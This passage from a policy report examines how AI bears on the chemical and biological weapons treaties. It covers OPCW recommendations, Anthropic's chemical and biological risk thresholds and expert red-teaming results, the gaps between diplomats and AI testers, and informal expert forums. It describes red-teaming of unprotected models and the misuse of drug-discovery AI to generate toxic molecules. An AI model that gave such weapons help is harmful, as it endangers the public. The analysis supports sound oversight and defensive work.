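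Supporters can reply that countries could build the tools together, that the proposed scientific mechanism could examine the tools, and that people would always make the final judgement. These measures would help, but a government that dislikes a finding can accuse the people who made the judgement of bias as easily as it can accuse the software.

The third objection is that nobody has the legal authority to act on the result. The BWC has no body to receive an alarm and no agreed procedure for an accused country to contest one. A government could still use its own AI analysis in the convention's existing complaint procedures. The working group's draft would create a forum to discuss verification, and in August delegations formally agreed on most of what that forum could cover.

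None of these objections rules out the national uses. Article IV already requires governments to prevent violations on their own territory, so they need no new treaty to check their laboratories with AI. For now, however, the lack of legal authority blocks the international system Trump described, and better technology would not change that.

### What the OPCW's scientists found

The OPCW has gone much further than the BWC. Its Scientific Advisory Board had already followed AI for years by April 2024, when the director-general invited ten outside experts to discuss it. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with existential risks from AI, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants, so the OPCW's staff had met a frontier developer a month before the Seoul summit.

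In October 2024 Morocco and the OPCW held a global conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member countries. The OPCW (2025) reports that the conference covered opportunities as well as risks, and stressed that developing countries should share in the benefits.

The OPCW also ran an AI Research Challenge to find ways to strengthen its work. The European Union and Britain paid for it, according to *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*. Four teams carried out projects in 2025. One, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, worked on AI that looks for distinctive chemical signatures in laboratory measurements, so that investigators can compare samples of chemical agents.

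The most thorough study came from a temporary working group of the Scientific Advisory Board, whose mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. The group had 15 members from 14 countries and met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June. The United States and the EU helped fund it and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so it had support from governments that disagree about AI governance elsewhere. The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published in March 2026 and contains 16 recommendations.

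On misuse, the group found that AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It was also concerned about automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely, which are still mostly confined to advanced research but are becoming easier to buy. As they spread, the signs that inspectors traditionally look for may become less reliable, because someone using a remote laboratory needs less equipment and fewer skilled colleagues of their own.

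The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer synthesis-planning software, especially those whose products anyone can use without an identity check, and to alert the listed companies to the risks. It also proposes a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, that national authorities could watch for. Both ideas are inexpensive and worth trying. However, the OPCW has no power over software companies, and here too most warnings would be false alarms, because nearly everyone who asks such a program an odd question will be a legitimate chemist.

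Most of the effort would go into using AI. Seven of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own inspections, training, recruitment or office tasks, three are mainly about misuse, and the rest mix the two. The most detailed one covers the declarations governments submit about their chemical industries. An AI system would translate them, convert old paper files into searchable data and extract the important fields, and an expert would review and approve each record. Related tools could look for inconsistencies between declarations or help identify chemicals from sensor readings.

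The group also suggests that the OPCW explore AI tools that could reveal new ways to make known chemical weapons, particularly from uncontrolled ingredients. Inspectors would then know what to look for, but the results would be an information hazard, like the list of toxic molecules that the Collaborations Pharmaceuticals team withheld. Before starting, the OPCW would need to decide who may see the results.

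In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the group's findings, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) emphasised that human control must remain central. They also explained that the group had left political questions to the director-general and the member countries. The group's advice was therefore technical and did not settle, for example, whether governments should regulate synthesis software.

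### What each treaty body can do with AI

| What a treaty body needs | OPCW | BWC |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | A standing board that can form working groups | A planned mechanism, still under negotiation |
| Data | Compulsory declarations and the results of inspections | Voluntary reports that many members do not submit |
| People to check a result | Inspectors and designated laboratories | The small Implementation Support Unit, which cannot inspect |
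| A next step after an alarm | Questions to the government, then possibly an inspection | Consultations between governments or a complaint to the Security Council |

If AI software found that a country's declared chemical production did not match its earlier declarations, OPCW staff could ask for an explanation, and inspectors could check the answer at the plant. They would also learn whether the software had been right, which would help them improve it. The BWC's Support Unit could run the same software on members' reports, but it has no inspectors and would rarely find out whether the software had been right.

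Even with the OPCW's advantages, better analysis of declarations will not reveal a plant that a government never declared or a new poison that the treaty's schedules don't list. The working group also concluded that the OPCW needs to hire data scientists and software engineers, and its members would have to pay for them.

Member states of the chemical weapons convention could discuss AI at their annual conference in The Hague, which opened on 23 November 2026 and was due to end on 27 November. The agenda included the 2027 work programme and budget, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. It was the first such conference for Sabrina Dallafior, the Swiss diplomat who became the OPCW's director-general in July. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain said AI could help with verification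 but "could also change the nature and prevalence of the threat". It devoted far more of the speech to Russia, which it called the gravest threat to the convention.

It is unclear whether the conference took any decision on the 16 recommendations. Members will have another opportunity to act on them at their review conference in 2028. In October, Britain had already asked members to use that conference to update verification in light of new technology, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

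## Why arms-control diplomats and AI safety specialists seldom meet

On 22 September 2026, the American developer Anthropic released the AI model Claude Opus 5.5, along with a summary of what its tests of the model had found about chemical and biological weapons. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) could read the summary that day, but the convention gave them no way to see the underlying evidence or question the people who had assessed it.

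### One test result

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches "CB-1" if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. It reaches "CB-2", which covers new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

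Anthropic based this partly on the finding that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for vetted users that it had described three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The earlier card explains the tests in more detail. Several use "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to get harmful help from a model, and the testers generally used a version without safeguards.

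| Test | What it measures | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by biology experts | How much the model helps with a catastrophic scenario, from 0 to 4 | Median score of 2 |
| Red-teaming by chemistry experts | The same | Two experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist; a third gave it 0 |
| Two long virology tasks | Planning of complex work from start to finish | 0.81 and 0.87, where anything above 0.80 is notable |
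| Virology questions with images | Specialist knowledge | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 |
| DNA screening | Whether designs could pass suppliers' checks and meet the other criteria | All criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| Group exercise on a crop disease | Whether general biologists with AI can match specialists on a defensive problem | Graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart |

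No expert gave the model the top score, which would have made it equal to a world-leading specialist. It rarely produced new ideas, and some of the quantities it gave were guesses. Users who knew the subject tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses.

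Anthropic is less certain about CB-1. It says it is hard to be fully confident that any model passes this threshold, but it treats its recent models as though they do. Opus 5.5 therefore has filters that check conversations in real time, and the company also restricts some biology research that could be used for good or harm.

The evidence is weakest on chemistry. All the automated tests concern biology, so the chemical assessment depends heavily on three experts, one of whom found the model almost useless. They may have disagreed because they tried different scenarios or because the experts themselves differ. The OPCW's scientists would be well placed to help design a better test.

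### Who sees the evidence

Anthropic publishes the experts' scores but not the scenarios they scored. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all its models together, gives further analysis, but the public version is redacted. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the tests and decided whether the model crossed a threshold.

Outside partners saw parts of the work. Frontier Design Group ran the exercise on crop disease. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science, helped develop the long virology tasks, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked on tests of biological design. None of these partners is a treaty body or a government institute. The card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research, but no such section for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*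 (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, among that model's outside evaluators.

AI safety institutes sometimes run their own tests and report problems to the developer. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026, lists red-teaming with the American institute under biological risk. In July, Anthropic reported that Britain's institute had tested Claude Opus 5 on cyberattacks. The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Anthropic (2026).

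AI safety institutes also compare methods through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have jointly tested, among other things, how models behave in different languages. Neither China nor any treaty secretariat was a founding member.

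A delegate's best route to the evidence is through her own government. A British delegate could ask the AI Security Institute what it knows, although it might be unable to share a company's confidential results with her. Liberia has no such institute, so its delegate can only read what is public or hope that a country with an institute will brief her.

### Mandates and ministries

None of the organisations involved has a duty to tell the treaty bodies about AI test results. Anthropic answers to its customers, its investors and the governments that regulate it. A safety institute advises its own ministers. The Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention serves the convention's members, who have not asked it to collect test results. An official who arranged a meeting between these groups would be doing extra work without a budget for it.

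Governments also divide the subject among ministries. In Britain, the AI Security Institute belongs to the technology department. The Foreign Office spoke for the country at the OPCW's Executive Council in October 2026, and the energy department published the British statement to the OPCW's annual conference a month later. A test result on toxic chemicals would have to pass through three departments, each with its own files, security rules and priorities, before it influenced what Britain says at the OPCW.

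The same division affects who gets invited to meetings. Switzerland wants ministers responsible for AI to attend its 2027 summit, and governments mostly nominated science and technology officials to the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. These choices are sensible for events that also cover jobs, energy and schools, but they mean disarmament officials have a say only if a colleague remembers to consult them.

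Divided responsibilities among ministries make contact between arms-control diplomats and AI safety specialists harder to start and easy to lose when an official changes jobs. Ministries can overcome this when a minister cares enough. The British government dealt with terrorism, disease and software together at the Bletchley summit, and South Korea has spoken about AI in both arms-control and AI safety institutions.

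### Different questions about the same weapon

Diplomats at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) mostly want to know whether a state is keeping its promise, while AI testers want to know what a model would let its users do. The answer to one question can be useless for the other. A model can cross the CB-1 threshold without any government breaking a treaty, and a test of Opus 5.5 will not show whether a state has a hidden weapons laboratory.

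The lower threshold describes individuals and groups with little training, so it is closer to the subject of Resolution 1540 than to the concerns of the BWC's members. The upper threshold, CB-2, is closer to the diplomats' traditional subject, secret state programmes. Such a programme has money and buildings but may lack a particular specialist, and intelligence services can watch for attempts to recruit one. A model that could do the specialist's job would remove that sign. Inspectors and diplomats who try to detect these programmes therefore have a strong interest in CB-2, even though a developer's immediate use for it is to decide on safeguards.

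The two groups also use words such as "reached" differently. At a treaty meeting, a finding that someone has crossed a line is an accusation that requires evidence. When Anthropic treats a model as having reached the CB-1 threshold, it is taking a precaution because it cannot rule out the danger. A diplomat who missed this difference could tell her government that chatbots now build weapons. An AI tester could wrongly assume that a treaty without inspectors has no legal force.

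Developers can redefine their thresholds, too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in an independent tracker of company policies, records that Anthropic changed its description of CB-2 in 2026. The old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording concerns whether a model could replace world-leading expertise throughout the development of a new weapon, a threshold that sounds harder to meet. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The BWC's members have kept Article I unchanged since 1972, and a diplomat could reasonably hesitate to base policy on a company standard that may change before her next meeting.

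These differences explain some misunderstandings better than they explain why the two groups seldom meet. People who ask different questions about the same weapon usually have something to learn from each other. Doctors and police, for example, cooperate after a suspected poisoning, even though one group wants to treat the victim and the other wants to find the culprit.

### Consensus and speed

A company can add a safeguard as soon as its managers decide to, but the BWC's members decide by consensus. So does the committee that oversees Resolution 1540, where Russia has objected to discussing new technology. A diplomat who wants AI included in an agreed text has to use time and favours to win support, and one state's refusal can undo that work. She may prefer to use her influence on a proposal that is nearly finished, such as the BWC's scientific advisory mechanism.

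Consensus rules do not prevent diplomats and AI specialists from meeting, however. UNIDIR and the Support Unit brought AI specialists to speak to BWC delegates without negotiating a treaty decision. The rules are therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of contact, though they explain the shortage of joint texts well.

AI safeguards can change faster than disarmament bodies meet. Constantin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It still barred sensitive work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The BWC working group met later that month and did not plan to meet again until December. Between those meetings, Anthropic published chemical and biological findings for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, then Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5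 and Haiku 5.5.

A delegate would not need to follow every release, which would be difficult anyway. Anthropic had already placed Opus 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2 in July, and it reached the same conclusion for each of those later models. It gave Haiku 5.5, a small model, only automated chemical and biological tests because, it said, the model was not at the frontier. A good briefing in July on what the two thresholds mean and how the company tests for them would still have been useful in December. The speed of AI development is a stronger reason to keep model names and scores out of a treaty than to avoid explaining the tests to the people who run it.

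### Secrecy and dangerous details

Full transcripts of the experts' sessions with the unprotected model would be an information hazard. Even a precise list of the model's errors could show a weapons programme where it still needed human specialists.

Treaty meetings are poor places to share records of AI tests, because a BWC member that is secretly violating the convention can send a delegate like any other, even to sessions closed to the press. OPCW inspectors routinely protect factories' confidential information, but the OPCW's member states created the confidentiality rules for chemical declarations and inspections, not for AI test records.

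Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well. The tests can reveal how a model works, and a poor result might embarrass the company or draw a regulator's attention. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects the public, the company or both. A government institute that uses classified knowledge about weapons in its tests may also be unable to tell a foreign diplomat what it asked the model.

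Much of what a treaty delegate needs to know would not help anyone make a weapon, though. This includes how many chemists took part in a company's tests, whether they agreed, which kinds of task the tests covered and what happened when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic already publishes a good deal of this. The risk of spreading dangerous information justifies withholding the test transcripts from delegates, but it doesn't explain why so few people discuss the published findings with them.

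Diplomats also have knowledge that the testers could use. For the Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. Their plans had serious gaps. The exercise was probably lawful because it was done on paper and for protective purposes, which the BWC permits. But a company planning to do such work in a laboratory would need careful advice on the general purpose criterion. BWC lawyers could give that advice, since they have spent decades working out where defence ends and weapons development begins.

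### Staff and money

The BWC's members raised the Support Unit from three posts to four at their 2022 review conference. Sending one officer to a week-long workshop on AI testing would take away a quarter of the unit for that week. The OPCW has about 500 staff, but most of them inspect sites, analyse samples or support that work. Britain gave the team that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, several times what UNIDIR received in 2025 for all its research on weapons and security.

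These figures come from different years and count different things, so they show only the rough difference in scale. Besides finding the money, the treaty bodies would have to compete with technology companies for data scientists. A safety institute can afford to send someone to Geneva, but a week of diplomatic statements may teach a machine-learning researcher little that she can use in her next test.

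The shortage of time is worst for small delegations. A country may have one diplomat in Geneva covering several disarmament treaties, and she can attend a lunchtime talk on AI only if she has no other commitments then. In November 2026, she would have spent much of her time for AI on another subject.

### Autonomous weapons fill the AI agenda

For disarmament diplomats, "AI" usually means autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026. Before the November talks in Geneva, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations.

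The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without launching negotiations. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times (2026). They did not commit to binding rules. The convention works by consensus, and Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Activists also blamed the United States for resisting stronger language, and pointed out that most countries supported work towards a new treaty.

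Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, thought governments had merely put off the problem for two years. Fihn has the better case if the aim was a treaty, since the diplomats got only permission to keep discussing one. Nakamitsu could fairly answer that the talks might have collapsed.

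"Diplomats are very slow," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the BWC working group. Brazil had co-sponsored the failed proposal, and the working group's final session was due to begin 16 days after the autonomous weapons talks ended. Meyer knows better than most how both conventions can stall, and he has raised AI in both. But he had to prepare for two difficult negotiations in a month, which left him little time for a San Francisco company's test results.

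Diplomats' calendars will remain crowded because the extra two years of talks on autonomous weapons overlap with the BWC's 2027 review conference and run up to the year of the OPCW's next review conference. Another long negotiation will occupy many of the diplomats who could otherwise learn about chemical and biological testing.

Disarmament diplomats have good reasons to put autonomous weapons ahead of the chemical and biological misuse of AI. An organised campaign addresses autonomous weapons, with support from the Pope and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and governments have a clear question to answer about how much human control a weapon should require. Activists told the Los Angeles Times that drones able to choose their own targets had already appeared in some conflicts. Chemical and biological misuse of AI has no campaign of similar size, and the practical evidence is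 still disputed. The disarmament community's work on AI may therefore include little on chemical and biological weapons.

### A rough measure of the separation

One way to measure the gap is to check whether each side consults people from the other's institutions. The table covers eight groups of participants, advisers or speakers whose names or affiliations are public. Government AI offices, AI developers and independent AI specialists count as the AI side, and treaty secretariats and disarmament offices count as the weapons side.

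| Who did the consulting | Whom they consulted or included | Was the other side there? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, session on testing, 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | No weapons body listed |
| International AI Safety Report, government panel, July 2025 | Mostly science and technology officials and academics | Nobody in a disarmament post |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Its writers and outside reviewers | No treaty secretariat |
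| Anthropic, tests of Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Its named partners for chemical and biological tests | No treaty body |
| OPCW, expert meeting, April 2024 | Ten outside experts | Yes, including Google DeepMind and IBM |
| Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters | Specialists on science and disarmament | Yes, the AI researcher Zeng Yi |
| UNIDIR and the Support Unit, BWC briefing, February 2026 | Four speakers | Yes, including the EU's AI Office |
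| UNIDIR and the Support Unit, BWC tools event, August 2026 | Research and biosecurity organisations | No developer or safety institute |

The weapons side had brought in AI specialists in three of its four cases, while the AI side had not included a weapons body in any of its four. This suggests the separation is uneven. Disarmament officials know they need to learn about AI and have started asking about it. AI developers and institutes seem to think they can learn what they need to know about weapons from biologists and security specialists, without the treaty bodies.

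Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they are not a random sample. Several weapons-side events were held to bring in outsiders, so they make that side look more open than it is in its ordinary meetings. Institutional labels also don't show each person's experience. A summit delegation listed as "Britain" may include someone who used to work on the BWC, and a reviewer from RAND may know the convention well. A fuller count would compare the names on the delegation lists of AI summits and BWC meetings, and trace each person's earlier jobs.

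### People who already work in both

The gap between the two fields is narrower among scientists than among diplomats. Anthropic recruited specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to test Mythos 5.1, and such specialists often understand the weapons far better than treaty delegates do. RAND assesses AI tools and has presented its work to BWC members, and UNODA ran a simulated outbreak with AI Safety Asia. Developers, biologists and diplomats also talk privately in unofficial dialogues.

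Some organisations appear in several of these forums. The Future of Life Institute sent a speaker to the BWC briefing on frontier AI in February 2026. Its founder, Max Tegmark, criticised governments in November for talking about autonomous weapons "for the 14th year". A campaign group can attend different meetings more easily than an official, who needs a mandate for each.

AI testing has weapons expertise but lacks people who can speak for the treaties, explain what they permit and take concerns back to governments. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a model's answer would work, but she has no authority to raise it with 190 countries.

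### When distance helps

Some distance between the two groups is useful. Developers let institutes test unreleased models because they expect the institutes to keep what they learn confidential. If test results could turn up in a dispute between Russia and the United States at the BWC, companies would probably share less and institutes would find fewer problems. Testers would also lose time as diplomats became involved in every choice of wording.

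The deadlock in the Biological Weapons Convention is another reason for caution. Iran and Russia have blocked or delayed work there on subjects much less contentious than American AI companies. An institute that needed the convention's approval for a test could wait for years. Technical work on model safeguards has moved faster, partly because it didn't need that approval.

These arguments apply to confidential evidence and decisions about individual models, but not to advice on treaty law, discussion of published methods or what to do after a real case. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Blocking an account ends only that company's involvement. The scientists might have been doing lawful research, in which case they deserved a fair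 hearing, or they might have been working for a government or a terrorist group.

Anthropic could see the scientists' conversations but had no power to inspect their laboratory. The police in their country could inspect it if someone alerted them. If the scientists worked for a state programme, those police would be little help, and another government would have to decide whether to use the BWC's complaint procedures. That government would need evidence from Anthropic, and its diplomats would need to know what can be proved from a model's records. The BWC has no procedure for a company to report such a case directly.

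## Informal meetings of AI developers, biosecurity experts and diplomats

Diplomats use the term "Track II" for unofficial talks among experts and former officials that are meant to inform governments. Multistakeholder forums are broader and also include companies, universities and campaign groups. At both kinds of meeting, people can discuss AI and weapons without a mandate from a treaty's members. One such forum, in Switzerland, prompted the best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons. Cases where unofficial talks on this subject changed an official text are much harder to find.

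### How unofficial talks work

A research institute, science academy or non-profit usually convenes these meetings, and a foundation or government pays for them. For example, two institutes ran talks from 2022 to 2024 on AI in nuclear command, with experts from the Security Council's five permanent members. The Future of Life Institute and a French regional initiative, Normandy for Peace, supported the talks, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). Governments sometimes host meetings themselves. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024) announced a June conference in Berlin on AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

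Many of these meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A government scientist can then question her country's official position without a rival delegation quoting her by name. But outsiders cannot tell who argued for a conclusion or how many participants agreed with it, although organisers sometimes acknowledge that there was disagreement. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which co-hosted the nuclear talks, called its summary of the December 2024 round "not a consensus document" because the experts had disagreed.

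A conclusion can reach a government in several steps:

1. The organisers write a summary or a list of recommendations.
2. They present it to serving officials, for example at a lunch during a treaty meeting or in private consultations.
3. A government adopts an idea as its own and submits it to other treaty members.
4. The members accept it, which under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires consensus.

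The organisers control only the first two steps. After that they depend on a willing government.

### The invitation from Spiez

Switzerland started the Spiez CONVERGENCE conferences in 2014 to examine how advances in chemistry and biology might affect the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions. The OPCW's director-general told the 2022 conference that the series continued a discussion begun in the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (OPCW (2022)). Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, organises the conferences jointly with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, with support from Swiss ministries.

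The organisers look for speakers whose research could affect the treaties. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) describes an audience of academics, company staff and government officials who work on chemical and biological weapons.

The organisers of the 2021 conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to explain how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they later wrote that the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). While preparing the talk, they tried misusing their own software, and within hours it produced the list of toxic molecules that they later withheld.

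The company's scientists described the episode in a March 2022 paper with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) calls for researchers to discuss misuse at scientific conferences and for universities to train students to recognise it. It also proposes controlled access to published models and a hotline for reporting suspicious work to the authorities.

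The conference led people at the company to consider a question they had no reason to ask in their ordinary work. The company's scientists said that their training did not cover misuse and that machine-learning research did not require them to think about it. Brackmann and colleagues, who work on the Swiss side, say other speakers have also rethought their research after being invited. In their experience, researchers' lack of awareness is often a bigger problem than their intentions.

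The warning then spread mainly among scientists. Carina Prunkl, one of the two peer reviewers the journal named, later helped lead the International AI Safety Report, which discusses the experiment. The warning also reached officials. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals (2024) gave a presentation at a chemical-security seminar of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The slides also described the software and services the company sells, so its interest in the attention was commercial as well as public-spirited.

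Spiez and the OPCW probably influenced each other. The OPCW's scientific advisers were already examining AI-assisted chemistry in September 2022, and the Spiez conference had grown out of their discussions, so the OPCW's later work on AI should not be credited to Spiez. Spiez Laboratory had presented earlier results directly to diplomats, for example during the 2018 chemical weapons review conference (Mogl and Schmidt 2018, *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*). The laboratory takes responsibility for its conference reports, which do not represent official Swiss policy.

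The organisers, Brackmann and colleagues, describe the warning as a wake-up call but add that an attacker would find it easier to use a known agent. They recall that 3D printing once caused similar alarm at their conferences, because people feared it would let weapons makers get around export controls. By 2022 it had not developed as feared. A forum that meets every few years can check such predictions later.

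### The rehearsal in Trieste

The BWC has no permanent body to advise its members on science. In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies held a mock meeting of such a body in Trieste, Italy, to test how one might work. They chose AI as the subject because interest in it had surged the year before.

The exercise began online in November 2023 with more than 75 experts from 40 countries, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Advancing global biosecurity through AI discussions*. A real version of this group would be open to experts from any member of the Biological Weapons Convention. A smaller group then simulated a formal meeting in Trieste, with a chair, rapporteurs, a science adviser and a stand-in for the convention's secretariat. Participants wore name tags without their countries to show that they spoke for themselves. The science adviser wrote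 a draft report overnight, which the organisers thought would take a real advisory body about a month.

The participants considered AI tools that design proteins immediately relevant to the convention, since someone might use them to design toxins. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some worried that attention to AI could draw resources away from older threats that are more likely and may be easier to carry out.

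One of the participants' more useful ideas was a primer for BWC members explaining what different AI tools can do with biological data and what else a user would need. They also suggested making AI a standing item for any future advisory body and setting up a temporary group of specialists. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* records these as points from the discussion, not as recommendations.

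The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) reports "compelling evidence" that a two-part advisory body was feasible and useful. That conclusion is too strong for a single rehearsal assessed by its own organisers. The organisers also claimed that the large and small groups each made a unique contribution, but according to their technical report, the Trieste breakout groups raised many of the same issues as the online round. The exercise did show that scientists from 32 countries, including Iran and the United States, could agree on an account of AI in two days, but it could not test whether their governments would agree to let them do so regularly.

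In December 2024 the organisers presented their findings at a lunch event in Geneva during the annual meeting of BWC members. The working group's current draft resembles the exercise in some ways, such as its temporary expert groups. But members were discussing a two-part body before the Trieste exercise, and the OPCW already uses temporary groups, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the exercise influenced the draft. Seventeen months after the exercise, the International Science Council (2025) still said the convention needed a dedicated advisory mechanism.

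### INHR's twenty recommendations

INHR, a non-profit group based in the United States and Geneva, came to biology through its work on military AI. It runs a dialogue on the safety of military AI systems with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The dialogue's members include retired generals, diplomats and people from the private sector. Its working group on AI and biology started in May 2024 and met BWC experts in Geneva and AI specialists in Shanghai during 2025.

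INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which the group circulated at the BWC that December, contains 20 proposals. They cover general-purpose models and biological design tools, but address only harms that could have a global impact. INHR argues that governments should make safety tests of such models routine and decide in advance what happens when a test finds a dangerous ability. It also wants evaluators to test models together with the robots and software they can control, because a model that looks safe by itself may be able to do more with these tools.

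INHR suggests that investors could require AI start-ups to train staff in biosecurity as a condition of funding, and that governments could impose rules where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. It also asks governments to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and check their customers, and proposes that they consider a way to give BWC members expert advice on AI.

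Fourteen organisations endorsed the document, including INHR itself, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India. Chinese, American, Russian and Indian institutions all endorsed it, which is impressive because their governments have disagreed about AI in almost every UN forum. However, the endorsers are not governments, and INHR notes that the recommendations do not reflect the views of every participant. No company that builds frontier models endorsed them.

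The text was aimed at treaty members, but the BWC's December meetings ended in deadlock, so delegates could not have adopted even its mildest proposals. Governments can still act at home on most of the proposals, since these concern national policy.

### Scientists, developers and Asilomar

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio signed a statement that proposed several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. Ministers meeting in Seoul two months later referred to the same conventions in a statement that China did not sign. The scientists may have influenced that statement, but diplomats could easily have thought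 of the treaties on their own.

NTI's AIxBio Global Forum grew out of a proposal in its 2023 report on AI and the life sciences. The forum gathers AI and biosecurity specialists to work on safeguards, including for biological design tools. The report's influence is clearer than the forum's, since Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, who co-wrote the report, presented its results to the Trieste exercise.

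The largest recent meeting was held on 8 and 9 April 2026 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on safeguards for genetic engineering. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 people from universities, think tanks, national laboratories, governments and the AI industry to discuss nuclear and biological risks. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the meeting produced seven principles and launched a continuing "Asilomar Process".

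Herzog and colleagues argue that AI companies often notice a new ability first but need weapons specialists to judge whether it poses a real danger. They want a standing forum where both groups decide which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Claude Mythos Preview shows why they think this is urgent. Anthropic had kept the model from general release the day before the meeting, a decision it made itself because of the model's hacking skills.

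### Where the recommendations agree

The table compares the main proposals from these forums. The Spiez entries come from the 2022 paper, and the Trieste entries are ideas that participants raised.

| Proposal | Supporters | Extent of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expert advice on AI for BWC members | Trieste, INHR | **Agree** |
| Regular contact between AI developers and outside experts | Trieste, INHR, NTI, Asilomar | **Agree** on contact, but propose different settings for it |
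| Training about misuse | Spiez paper, INHR | **Agree**; the paper focuses on students, INHR also on companies and officials |
| A way to pass on warnings | Spiez paper, INHR | **Partly agree**; the paper wants a hotline to the authorities, INHR wants governments to share information |
| Limits on AI help with weapons | Beijing scientists, INHR | **Partly agree**; the scientists want a red line, INHR wants thresholds and tests |
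| Controlled access to risky models | Spiez paper, INHR | **Partly agree**; the paper recommends it, INHR asks governments to consider it |

Agreement is strongest on advice, contact and training, which cost little and restrict nobody, and weaker on proposals to limit who can use a model. Some of the Trieste participants feared that strict rules would harm biosecurity research, while others wanted cautious controls but recognised that these might keep useful tools from poorer countries. The same concern has made several governments at the UN wary of new controls.

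### Who was in the room

Organisers often say these meetings connect AI with arms control. For treaty work, one test of that claim is whether a meeting included both serving treaty diplomats and the people who test models for AI developers, because these two groups rarely meet elsewhere.

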